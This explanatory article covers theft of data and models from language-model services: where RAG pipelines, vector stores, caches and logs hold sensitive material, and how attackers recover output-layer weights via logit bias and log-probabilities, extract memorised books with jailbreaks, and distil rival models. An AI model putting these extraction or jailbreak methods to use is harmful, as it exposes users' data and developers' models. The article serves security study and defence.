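# Theft of data and models from inference endpoints, vector databases and retrieval pipelines

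## What a model service stores and who can reach it

A large language model is a program that continues text. Training adjusts its weights, a very large set of numbers, until the model is good at predicting the text of books, web pages and other writing. The trained model then uses those weights to respond to new text. Most companies rent a model rather than train their own. Their software sends requests to an inference endpoint, the network address where a running model accepts text and returns an answer. Many companies also connect the model to their own files so that staff can ask about contracts, patients or source code.

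A model service stores two valuable assets: the model, which its developer paid to train, and the data of everyone who uses it. OWASP, a security nonprofit, ranks the risks of language-model applications. According to SC Media, its 2026 edition puts disclosure of sensitive information second, behind prompt injection (text that steers a model away from its operator's instructions).

Tracing one question through the service shows where each valuable asset is. Suppose a purchasing manager at a manufacturing company asks the company's assistant what price the company agreed with its Rotterdam supplier. The answer is in a contract on the company's file server, but the model has never processed that contract. The assistant therefore uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software fetches relevant documents and adds them to the prompt (the text the model receives) before the model answers.

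### From login to search

When the manager logs in, the company's identity system passes the assistant a verified name and email address. The assistant also has its own credential, an API key, which is a long secret string it attaches to every request so that the model's provider can tell which account to bill. Anyone with a copy of the key can run requests at the company's expense and may also be able to open any files the company stores with the provider.

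Long before the question arrived, other software had cut each document into chunks, passages that the system stores and fetches as single units. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes chunk size as a compromise, because large chunks obscure their main point and small ones break up the meaning. OpenAI's file search tool defaults to chunks of 800 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), with an overlap of 400 between neighbours. At those settings, a 10,000-token contract becomes 24 chunks, and nearly every sentence in it is stored twice.

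A separate network, the embedding model, then converts each chunk into an embedding, a fixed-length list of numbers that represents the text. Similar texts get embeddings that are close together. OpenAI's *Vector embeddings* gives default lengths of 1,536 and 3,072 numbers for two of the company's models.

Say that the embedding model turns the manager's question into (0.8, 0.6, 0). The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two lists when one draws them as arrows from the same point:

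cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| × |d|)

The top of the fraction is the dot product, which is found by multiplying each number in one list by the number in the same position in the other and adding the results. The bottom is the product of the two arrows' lengths. All the arrows in this example have length 1, so the dot product alone gives the answer.

| Chunk | Embedding | Cosine similarity to the question |
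|---|---|---|
| Price schedule in the Rotterdam contract | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 0.48 + 0.48 + 0 = 0.96 |
| Email about Rotterdam delivery dates | (0.8, 0, 0.6) | 0.64 + 0 + 0 = 0.64 |
| Price list of a different supplier | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 0 + 0.36 + 0 = 0.36 |
| Canteen menu | (0, 0, 1) | 0 |

Because the lengths are divided out, the cosine depends only on direction. If the first embedding were (3, 4, 0), five times as long, the dot product would rise to 4.8 but the cosine would stay at 0.96. OpenAI scales its embeddings to length 1 by default, so software can skip the division.

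Top-k retrieval sorts the chunks by this score and returns the k highest. With k = 2, the manager's question brings back the price schedule and the delivery email. A plain top-k search returns two chunks even when nothing in the store is relevant, unless the operator sets a minimum score, an option described in OpenAI's *Retrieval*. Almost any question therefore pulls some company text out of the store. A post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Understanding Chunking and Duplicate File Handling in OpenAI's Vector Store*, quotes a default ceiling of 20 chunks per answer, or 16,000 tokens at 800 tokens per chunk. Working systems usually refine the choice further. OpenAI's tool, for instance, rewrites the question, runs a keyword search alongside the semantic one and reranks the combined results.

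A retrieval pipeline searches a vector database, which Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?*, divide into an index and a storage layer. The index finds the closest embeddings and returns their identifiers, and the system then fetches the matching records from the storage layer. A thief who reaches the storage layer finds the company's working documents gathered in one place. The embeddings are valuable even without the text, because embedding inversion can reconstruct much of a passage from its embedding.

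### From prompt to memory

The assistant now assembles the prompt. It starts with the system prompt, which *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) defines as a fixed block of operator instructions, unseen by the end user, that sets the chatbot's persona, permissions and policy. It then adds the retrieved chunks, any earlier turns of the conversation, and finally the manager's question. Microsoft describes the same sequence for its 365 Copilot assistant, which looks up the organisation's index, sends a modified prompt to the model, and consults the index again after the model answers.

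A competitor might want the system prompt because it contains much of the design work behind a product. An intruder would look in it for the names of internal tools and, where developers have been careless, for passwords. In 2026, OWASP advised developers to assume that outsiders can discover the system prompt and to keep credentials out of it. Customers' prompts are often more sensitive, since people paste in whatever they need help with. The assembled prompt contains all of this in readable form.

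A retrieval system also mixes text from people the company trusts with text from people it does not. *A Security Meta-Model for Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Nouyep, Salva and Puys, 2026) identifies two trust boundaries in such a system, one where outside documents enter the store and one where retrieved passages enter the prompt. Past the second boundary, text from a stranger's document appears alongside the operator's instructions, and the model may follow any instructions it contains, which is called indirect prompt injection.

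At the endpoint, the provider's server runs the prompt through the weights to produce a logit, or raw score, for every token that could come next. It converts the logits into probabilities, picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. The weights are the most expensive item in the chain. Anyone with a copy of them has the model and can run it without paying, retrain it, and remove the developer's filters and monitoring.

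While generating an answer, a model server builds up a KV cache. For each token of a prompt, every layer calculates two lists of numbers, a key and a value, which the model uses when it processes later tokens. These do not change as the answer grows, so the server stores them instead of recalculating them at each step. It can also reuse them for a later prompt that begins the same way, which saves a good deal of computation when an assistant opens every request with the same long system prompt. The match must be exact, because a token's keys and values depend on the text before it. OpenAI may hold encrypted keys and values on its GPU machines for up to 24 hours. The cache is useful to a thief because it contains data derived from other people's prompts. Where customers share a cache, an unusually quick response can also reveal that somebody else recently sent a prompt with the same opening.

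The manager's question and the answer also go into logs. By default, OpenAI keeps prompts and responses for up to 30 days to detect abuse, or longer if the law requires it. The customer often has a second record. Microsoft, for example, stores Copilot conversations and gives administrators tools to search them. Logs attract thieves because they hold many people's questions and remain after the conversations end.

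Some customers obtain zero data retention, a provider's promise not to keep prompts or answers after serving a request. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) restates that promise, with an exception for images that its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material. OpenAI's documentation lists vector stores, uploaded files and saved conversations as ineligible. These remain on its servers until the customer deletes them, so a company with zero data retention can still have the documents used to answer its prompts stored there indefinitely.

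Finally, the assistant may write to its agent memory, which stores records of past interactions for retrieval in later sessions. A record might note that a user handles the Rotterdam contract and prefers short answers. Nouyep and colleagues count conversational memory as a separate attack surface from the document store. A thief who steals it gets a profile of one person, condensed from months of conversations.

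### Why retrieval changes the problem

On a file server, the operating system checks a person's permissions every time they open a document. The chunks in a vector database are copies, and that check does not apply to them. A search returns the chunks most similar to the query, regardless of who may read the original document. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) points out that retrieval libraries such as FAISS, a widely used tool for nearest-neighbour search, do not track document ownership, so the surrounding system has to. The indexing software adds to the problem because it needs permission to read nearly everything in order to serve every user.

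Vendors respond by copying the permissions along with the documents, but the copies go out of date. In the managed retrieval service described in AWS's *Access Control Lists awareness enablement*, group memberships are only as current as the last synchronisation. If the purchasing manager moves to another department, the index may keep treating the manager as a member of the old group until the next synchronisation. For some sources, the service can also check permissions with the original system when a user asks a question. AWS still warns customers that its filter is not a security boundary, because it accepts whatever identity the customer's application supplies.

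More copies appear after the search. By the time the manager has an answer, the agreed price may be in two overlapping chunks, the KV cache, the provider's log, the company's own log and a memory note. Restricting access to the contract on the file server will, at best, correct the chunks at the next synchronisation, and will leave the logs unchanged.

### Where an attacker can stand

*RAG Security and Privacy* (Arzanipour, Behnia and colleagues, 2025) classifies attackers by whether they can see inside the system or only its answers, and by whether they already know some of its data. The weakest attacker has neither advantage and the strongest has both. This classification is a good guide to how hard an attack will be, but it is less help in choosing a defence. That choice depends on where the attacker gets in, and seven positions are worth distinguishing.

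An ordinary user has a login and can ask questions. Someone who writes a document in the index may have no account, such as a job applicant who submits a CV or a supplier who emails an invoice. Most of the research has been on this second kind of access. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts 64 papers on attacks. In 42 of them, the attacker plants content in the store before retrieval, mostly to corrupt the answers, and in 16 the attacker tries to get private content out.

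Another tenant is a different customer of the same system. OWASP's *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses* describes how a search by one group can return another group's embeddings when both use the same database. A network observer, such as the operator of a Wi-Fi hotspot, can measure only the size and timing of encrypted packets. A reader of the database has obtained a backup or a password, or has found a server left open to the internet. An intruder on the server runs code on the machine that holds the weights.

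The provider, and any reseller who buys access in bulk and passes requests along, can obtain customers' data without breaking in, because customers send it to them. Operators of outside tools can also receive this data. OpenAI notes that when an assistant calls a third party's tool server, that party's retention policy governs the data it receives.

| Position | Reads directly | Can obtain indirectly |
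|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user | Answers to their own questions | System prompt, source documents and memories, through questioning; some of the weights, or a working imitation of the model, from many answers |
| Author of an indexed document | Nothing | Other users' prompts, documents and memories, and any keys in the prompt, if the model obeys planted text and has a way to send data out |
| Another tenant | Their own data; a neighbour's chunks if the separation fails | Other customers' prompts, from the timing of a shared cache; facts about their documents, from search results |
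| Network observer | Size and timing of encrypted traffic | Topics, and sometimes wording, of prompts and answers |
| Reader of the database | Embeddings, usually with the text of the chunks; memories and logs if they are in the same store | Source text, from embeddings alone |
| Intruder on the server | Weights, system prompts, prompts in progress, KV cache, API keys on the machine | Databases and logs that those keys open |
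| Provider or reseller | Prompts and answers in transit, and whatever it retains; for a provider, also the weights it hosts and any files and vector stores on its servers | A copy of another developer's model, by training on the answers that pass through |

An attacker who has the access described in one row can use it to gain the access in another. For example, a user who extracts a database password left in a system prompt can then read the database. Li and colleagues measured the step from reading a database to corrupting it. They used stolen embeddings to work out where to place a few malicious entries so that most searches would return them. With a tenth of the embeddings, the attack was more than half as effective as with all of them.

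## Recovering parameters and training text through an API

An ordinary user of an inference endpoint cannot see the model's weights, but the server uses them to calculate every answer, so a user who collects enough answers can sometimes infer the weights. This is one form of model extraction, which means learning a model's parameters or behaviour from its answers. The attacker needs only access to the API (application programming interface), the set of requests the endpoint accepts and the fields it returns.

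*Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) showed how easily an attacker can recover the parameters of small models. The simplest target was logistic regression, a classifier that gives the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. It multiplies each input feature by a weight, adds the results and a constant to get a total t, and converts t into a probability p = 1 / (1 + e^−t). An attacker can calculate t from p using t = ln(p / (1 − p)), so each answer gives one linear equation in the unknown weights and constant. A model with d features has d weights and one constant, so d + 1 independent queries are enough to recover them all.

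An attacker can recover a logistic regression model with one feature, x, in two queries. Sending x = 0 returns a probability of 0.731, which corresponds to log-odds of 1, so the constant is 1. Sending x = 1 returns 0.953, which corresponds to log-odds of 3, so the weight is 2. The attacker can then calculate every answer the service would give.

On the yes-or-no datasets that Tramèr and colleagues tried, the attack needed 41 queries on average. They also attacked models they had trained in their own account on Amazon's prediction service, and copied a handwritten-digit classifier in 70 seconds with 650 queries. The copy agreed with the original on every input they tested. Small neural networks were harder to copy because their equations are not linear. One with 2,225 unknowns needed 11,125 queries before the copy matched it on more than 99.9% of inputs.

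Hiding the probabilities gives only partial protection. When the service returned only a label, the researchers could still copy several kinds of model closely enough to match their outputs on over 99% of possible inputs, though they needed up to 100 times as many queries as when it returned probabilities.

### The last layer of a language model

For years, exact copying worked only on small networks with a simple design. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered part of much larger models by starting at the output layer.

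The last step of a language model is much simpler than the rest. After many layers of calculation, the model has condensed the prompt into a hidden vector h, a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers. It then multiplies h by a matrix W to get a logit for every token in its vocabulary:

z = W h

W has one row for each token and one column for each number in h. The length of h is the model's hidden dimension, or width. LLaMA 7B, an open model from Meta, has a vocabulary of 32,000 and a hidden dimension of 4,096, so 4,096 numbers determine all 32,000 logits.

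A toy model with five tokens and a hidden dimension of two shows why this reveals the dimension. The three prompts have hidden vectors (1, 2), (3, 1) and (2, −1). The attacker cannot see these vectors or the rows of W.

| Token | Row of W | Logit, prompt 1 | Logit, prompt 2 | Logit, prompt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| B | (0, 1) | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| C | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| D | (2, −1) | 0 | 5 | 5 |
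| E | (1, −1) | −1 | 2 | 3 |

Token D's logit for prompt 2, for example, is 2 × 3 + (−1) × 1 = 5. In every row, the third logit equals the second minus the first. Every list of logits is a mixture of the two columns of W, so a fourth prompt's list would also be a mixture of the first two lists. An attacker can therefore find the hidden dimension by adding prompts until every new list of logits is a mixture of the earlier ones.

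Real logits contain rounding errors, so the match is never exact. An attacker can allow for these errors by using singular value decomposition, which breaks a table of numbers into a sum of simple patterns and gives each one a singular value that measures its size. The singular values for the logits above are 9.49, 4.47 and 0, so two patterns account for the whole table. In a real model the later values are tiny instead of zero, so the attacker looks for a sharp drop. On Pythia 1.4B, an open model with a hidden dimension of 2,048, Carlini and colleagues found the drop at 2,047.

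The decomposition also yields W, but only up to a linear transformation. Doubling every number in W and halving every number in h leaves the logits unchanged. More generally, W h = (W G)(G⁻¹ h) for any invertible matrix G, and the attacker recovers W G without knowing G. In the toy case, the logits for prompts 1 and 2 form one such matrix W G. Its row for token A is (1, 3), while the true row in W is (1, 0). Multiplying (1, 3) by the corresponding hidden vector for prompt 3, (−1, 1), gives −1 + 3 = 2, the correct logit.

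Carlini and colleagues knew of no commercial API that returned all the logits, but two features of OpenAI's API let an attacker work out the differences between them. The API returned log-probabilities (the logarithms of the probabilities) for the five most likely tokens, and it accepted a logit bias, a number that the customer adds to a token's logit to make that token more or less likely. Converting logits to log-probabilities subtracts the same amount from every logit, so the differences between them don't change. An attacker can add a large bias to four tokens, which lifts them into the top five alongside the token that is normally most likely, and then subtract the bias from the differences.

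For prompt 1 in the table, C has the highest logit, 3, and A has a logit of 1. Adding a bias of 10 raises A to 11, which is 8 above C. Subtracting the bias from 8 gives the true gap of −2. At four tokens per query, a vocabulary of 100,000 takes 25,000 queries for each prompt. Finding only the hidden dimension takes fewer queries, because the attacker needs only slightly more tokens than the dimension.

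OpenAI allowed the researchers to try this on its models and confirmed that the dimensions they found were correct.

| OpenAI model | Hidden dimension | Cost of finding it | Cost of recovering W |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld at OpenAI's request | $200 | About $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld at OpenAI's request | $800 | About $8,000 (estimate) |

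Extracting the whole of W cost under $20 for ada and babbage, two small models that OpenAI has since retired. The researchers chose not to extract W from the GPT-3.5 models. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) independently estimated the hidden dimension of gpt-3.5-turbo at about 4,096 in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*. They measured 4,600 to 4,650 but partly guessed the lower figure, reasoning that faulty outputs had inflated the measurement and that designers usually choose powers of two.

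Carlini and colleagues warned the affected providers before publishing, and both OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. The surest defence is to remove logit bias, which every version of the attack needs, but customers use it to steer or restrict what a model writes. Replacing it with a list of forbidden tokens would preserve some of that use. A provider can also refuse requests that combine logit bias with log-probabilities. The attacker then has to adjust the biases until the model outputs a different token, and infer the differences between logits from those adjustments. The best version of this attack took 3.7 queries per logit, compared with a quarter of a query when log-probabilities were available.

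### What log-probabilities still reveal

Researchers disagree about how much providers still expose. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) says that most commercial providers now return a log-probability only for the token the model generated, and no longer accept logit bias. *What do your logits know?* (Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues, 2026) says that many leading APIs reveal the top 20 log-probabilities. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) describes an OpenAI API that still accepted logit bias. The attacks below therefore work against only some services.

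Even the most restricted of these interfaces reveals roughly how large a model is. Ellis and colleagues use strange strings of characters after which many different tokens are plausible, and send each string repeatedly until the model has produced a wide range of tokens. They keep the tokens that appeared under a large shared set of prompts, arrange their log-probabilities in a table, and estimate the model's hidden dimension from the point where the table's spectrum changes. Across 32 open models, the estimate was off by 23% on average and exactly right for four.

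They also measured how long a model takes to begin answering very long prompts, which depends on its number of layers. From this they estimated the number of layers and the total parameter count. For models above three billion parameters, the average error in each was about 50%, even when they supplied the correct hidden dimension.

The cost is prohibitive for most purposes. A typical target took about 400 billion tokens, which would cost $400,000 at an illustrative price of $1 per million. The researchers tested only models they ran themselves.

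Hiding log-probabilities does not protect the logits if a service still accepts logit bias. Earlier attacks could recover only the gaps between logits, since logits of 30 and 28 give the same probabilities as 29.875 and 27.875. Chen and Gong (2026), in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, found a way to distinguish such cases. Computers store these numbers with limited precision, and the storable values are twice as far apart just above 32 as just below it. A bias of 2 raises the first token's logit to exactly 32 in one case and to 31.875 in the other. With a suitable bias on the second token, the computer rounds that token's score differently in the two cases, so a different token has the highest score.

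At most 52 queries of this kind recover two exact logits if the server always picks the highest-scoring token, its scores do not vary between requests, and the attacker knows their approximate range. An extended version of the method, which also searches for that range, succeeded on all 128 test inputs for a small Qwen model in each of three common serving programs. Chen and Gong also recovered a tiny model's output layer, a 512-by-64 matrix, up to a linear transformation. In their tests, the leak disappeared when the server subtracted the largest logit from all the others before adding the bias.

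An attacker can in principle determine W more precisely from the shape that the logits form. Nearly all current models rescale the hidden vector to a standard length before the final multiplication, so the hidden vectors lie on a sphere and the logits lie on a stretched sphere, an ellipse in many dimensions. Fitting that ellipse removes much of the uncertainty about G. Finlayson and colleagues did this in 2025 for a model with a hidden dimension of 64, but the computing time grows with the sixth power of the dimension, so a model with a dimension of 4,096 would take about 69 billion times as long. They propose using this difficulty to authenticate outputs, because someone who knows the ellipse can check whether a set of log-probabilities came from the model, and an outsider cannot easily forge them.

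Log-probabilities also help someone imitate a model without recovering any weights. *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access* (2026) calculates how much a list of the top K tokens leaves unknown. If the API returns exact log-probabilities, the uncertainty equals the total probability of the unlisted tokens. For example, when the 20 listed tokens account for 97% of the probability, any two sets of probabilities that fit the list can differ by at most 3 percentage points on any outcome.

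The same scores can reveal details of the prompt. Fedzechkina and colleagues showed images to three open models and asked for a one-word answer to questions such as whether the picture contained a blue sphere. A simple classifier could use the highest logits for that answer to predict the sphere's size and material, which were not mentioned in the question, and to some degree the other objects in the picture. The logits for "yes" and "no" alone revealed little beyond whether the image was blurred or noisy. An application that displays log-probabilities may therefore disclose parts of an input that the viewer is not authorized to see. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) considers an attacker who uses log-probabilities to work out a hidden prompt.

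### Memorised training text

A model's weights also hold some of its training text, which the model can sometimes reproduce almost word for word. Researchers call this memorisation. An attacker can extract a memorised passage without log-probabilities, using only a prompt that starts the model reproducing it.

Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested whether they could extract books from four commercial models in August and September 2025. They first gave each model the opening words of a book and asked it to continue. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 did so, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused until the researchers used a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards. If the reply matched enough of the real text, the researchers kept asking for more, without supplying any more of the book, until the model refused or reached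 an ending, or they reached a fixed limit on requests.

To avoid counting chance resemblances, they included only near-verbatim passages of at least 100 words. These are the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*:

| Model | Jailbreak used | Share of book recovered | Longest passage | Cost of second phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Yes | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
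| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | No | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

Harry Potter was unusually successful. The researchers tried thirteen books, eleven of them in copyright, and mostly chose titles that an open Llama model was known to have memorised heavily. Even so, most runs recovered 10% of the book or less. Claude produced more than 94% of each of Harry Potter, *1984*, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*. All four models failed the first phase on *The Duchess War* and on a novel published in July 2025, after their training data ended. The failure on the newer novel is good evidence that the successful runs drew on memory.

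The table can't be used to rank the models by how much they memorised, because Ahmed and colleagues tuned the settings for each one and mostly reported the best run. A model can also have a low figure because it refused requests. GPT-4.1 stopped at the end of the first chapter, but produced more text when the researchers started again at each chapter and repeated requests it had refused. The researchers notified the four developers in September 2025, and three months later the procedure still worked on some of the systems.

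Memorised training text is a greater danger when it is private, because a thief gains little from extracting a novel that anyone can buy. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that average memorisation rates can look low while rare or oddly formatted text, such as email addresses and phone numbers, remains much more exposed.

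Recovering a model's parameters can also expose its training data. This matters most to a company that fine-tunes a model, which means continuing its training on a smaller collection such as support tickets or medical notes. Tramèr and colleagues demonstrated the risk in an older type of classifier that uses some of its training examples directly in its calculations. By solving for the classifier's unknown parameters, they recovered recognisable images of the handwritten digits it used.

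Zhao and colleagues describe experiments on language models using canaries, made-up strings that researchers insert into the training data and later try to extract. The models leaked a canary more often the more exposure it had received in training. Fine-tuning often passes over a small dataset several times, so a company has reason to expect some leakage. The recovery rates Ahmed and colleagues found for famous books are a poor guide to how much, because they did not test models fine-tuned on private records. A company can get a better estimate by planting its own canaries before it fine-tunes.

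A model fine-tuned on a company's documents cannot check who is allowed to read them, so anyone who can query the model can try to extract them. If the company keeps the documents in a retrieval system instead, it can withhold a document from a particular user or delete it.

### How much of the model an attacker gets

Papers often describe these attacks as stealing models. This is accurate for the classifiers of 2016, where the attacker ended up with a copy that gave the same answers, but misleading for language models, where the attacker recovers only W. In LLaMA 7B, W contains 32,000 × 4,096 numbers, or about 131 million, which is roughly 2% of the model. In the 65-billion-parameter version, the share is about 0.4%. W can't be used to answer questions without the layers that turn a prompt into a hidden vector, and the attacker doesn't have those. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate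 practical consequences of recovering W, and no obvious way to extend their method to a second layer.

Later accounts have sometimes claimed more than the experiments showed. In their survey, Zhao and colleagues cite the attack as a sign that thieves can take the capabilities of commercial models for a modest sum. They also say that recovering all the parameters is impractical for models with billions of them, which is much closer to the experimental results.

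The hidden dimension has some value to a competitor, who can use it to roughly estimate a model's size and running costs. In 2024, Finlayson and colleagues estimated that gpt-3.5-turbo had a hidden dimension of 4,096 and inferred that it probably used around seven billion parameters for each token. They did not think this would help a rival improve its own model. Recovered passages from books would not help with that either, because they contain none of the model's ability to write or reason. To get that ability, a thief has to train a copy on the model's answers or steal the weight files.

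## Training a copy on a model's answers

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones that cost less to run. Distilling a competitor's model through its API usually breaks the competitor's terms of service, and providers call this a distillation attack. The attack requires only a customer account and, unlike parameter recovery, produces a working model with some of the teacher's skill.

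### From prompts to a trained student

An attacker begins with prompts, which determine what the student model will learn. Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, distinguish how many different prompts an attacker has from how many requests they can send in total. Good prompts are expensive to produce in bulk, but repeating one costs only the price of another answer. With 5,000 maths problems and a budget of 20,000 requests, an attacker could collect four solutions to each problem and discard the wrong ones.

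The most useful answers include a reasoning trace, the working that many recent models write before their final answer. A student trained on traces learns how to break a problem into steps, and the collection of traces can be small. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation published by AsiaOne, describes a November 2024 paper from Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with GPT-4o mini, and assembled 10,750 bilingual examples to train a 72-billion-parameter model from Alibaba.

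The student then learns to predict the teacher's text one token at a time. If the student gives probability p to the token the teacher wrote, its error on that token is −ln p, which falls from 1.61 at p = 0.2 to 0.22 at p = 0.8. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce the average error over all the collected answers.

An attacker can also use the teacher as a grader. The student attempts a task, the teacher scores the attempt against a list of criteria, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. This form of reinforcement learning suits tasks such as writing, where no simple program can check the result. For maths and code, the attacker can often check answers automatically, without the teacher.

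Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, compared distillation, reinforcement learning and a combination of the two on three sets of maths problems. Reinforcement learning alone beat distillation alone for almost every model they tried. Distillation followed by reinforcement learning beat both, though they had the resources to test the combination only on models of up to three billion parameters.

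Distillation works well with reinforcement learning, which can only strengthen correct answers that the student sometimes produces. If a student solves a problem with probability p, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. At one success per thousand attempts, 100 attempts give a 10% chance of a correct answer. If distillation raises the success rate to one in fifty, that chance rises to 87%, even though the student still fails nearly every time.

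### What the student gains and lacks

*How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2026) measured how much a model can gain from training on a commercial model's output. The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, which returns an answer and a summary of its reasoning but withholds the full trace. They trained a separate model to expand the summaries into detailed working, then trained small student models on the result. A Llama student scored 52.4% on MATH500, a set of competition math problems, compared with 16.4% for one trained on the original summaries and answers.

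That comparison exaggerates the benefit, because training on short answers can make a student worse. A Qwen student in the same study fell from 71.2% to 61.0% on MATH500 after training on answers alone. The results on JEEBench, a set of physics, chemistry and maths problems, are more informative. A Qwen student scored 31.6% after training on the expanded summaries, but 19.7% after training on traces from the weak open model that the researchers had used to build their expander, so most of the difference probably came from GPT-5.4 mini.

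A thief who steals the weights gets much more.

| | Stolen weights | Distilled student |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | All of the original's | Some of them, mostly in areas the prompts covered |
| Further training | None needed | Needs a base model, computing power and skilled staff |
| Cost of running it | The same as the original | Often lower, because the student can be smaller |
| Safeguards | Trained refusals remain until the thief removes them | Only those the student picks up or its developer adds |

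In an April 2026 White House memo, President Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that foreign developers could not reproduce the full capabilities of American models by training on the models' answers, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). He was concerned that they could sell similar models more cheaply and strip out the safety measures.

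A student model can outperform its teacher because its developer can add other training. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, announced its Kimi-K3 model in July 2026. US agencies say that Moonshot trained it partly on answers from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Kimi-K3 beat Fable 5 on 12 of 35 benchmarks, according to Moonshot's own figures. Benchmark scores therefore cannot show how much of a model's ability came from distillation.

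### The campaigns that providers reported

The most detailed public account is Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026). The company said that three Chinese developers had generated over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Developer | Exchanges | Main targets | Evidence Anthropic described |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, censor-friendly alternatives to politically sensitive questions | Synchronised traffic and shared payment methods; request metadata that led to specific researchers |
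| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision | Request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use by agents | Request metadata and infrastructure; timing that matched the company's public product plans |

MiniMax accounts for almost four-fifths of the total and DeepSeek for about 1%, though even DeepSeek's share is large compared with the 10,750 examples in the Shanghai study. Some of DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, which would produce traces for a student model to learn from.

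Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the developers bought it through proxy services, which resell access and spread requests over many accounts and cloud platforms. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it.

Anthropic said it was highly confident in its attributions, which also relied on IP addresses and, in some cases, reports from other companies that had seen the same activity. Outsiders cannot check most of this evidence. The MiniMax case is the most persuasive, because Anthropic observed the activity before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

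The exchange counts are less certain than the attributions. Engineers at a Chinese company might use Claude through a reseller to write software, which would break Anthropic's rules but would not be distillation. Anthropic said that the volume, structure and focus of the prompts differed from normal use, but the counts depend on its own sorting of the traffic. It also has a commercial interest in the subject, and used the same post to argue for controls on chip exports. *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that many online commentators had little sympathy, since Anthropic had paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over books it allegedly downloaded from pirate libraries.

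Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a similar problem that month. It attributed frequent attempts to extract Gemini's abilities to private companies and researchers around the world, rather than to China in particular. One campaign used more than 100,000 prompts to try to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning, apparently to reproduce its skills in languages other than English. Google said its systems recognised the campaign in real time and protected the reasoning traces.

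Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. According to ThePrint, Anthropic attributed distillation attacks in that period to seven Chinese developers and linked the largest attack to operators connected with Alibaba.

### The September 2026 advisory

On September 8, 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) issued a joint advisory formally accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models over millions of requests, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies also say that distillation is the core of these companies' development strategy.

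The agencies made three recommendations to American AI companies:

1. Detect suspicious prompts, accounts and networks, and act against them.
2. Subtly alter responses to suspected distillation requests, so that the answers are less useful for training.
3. Share intelligence with other model providers, cloud platforms and resellers, so that they can recognise a campaign spread over several services.

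The advisory also lists the American models that each company used. It names 12 that DeepSeek allegedly distilled "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train its V3 and R1 models. These dates conflict, because at least five of the 12 came out after DeepSeek had released both V3 and R1. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024, according to SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up*, and the advisory itself puts R1's release in early 2025.

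| Alleged source for V3 and R1 | Release | After the original V3 and R1? | After mid-2025? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | Yes | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | Yes | No |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | Yes | Borderline |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Yes | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 29, 2025 | Yes | Yes |

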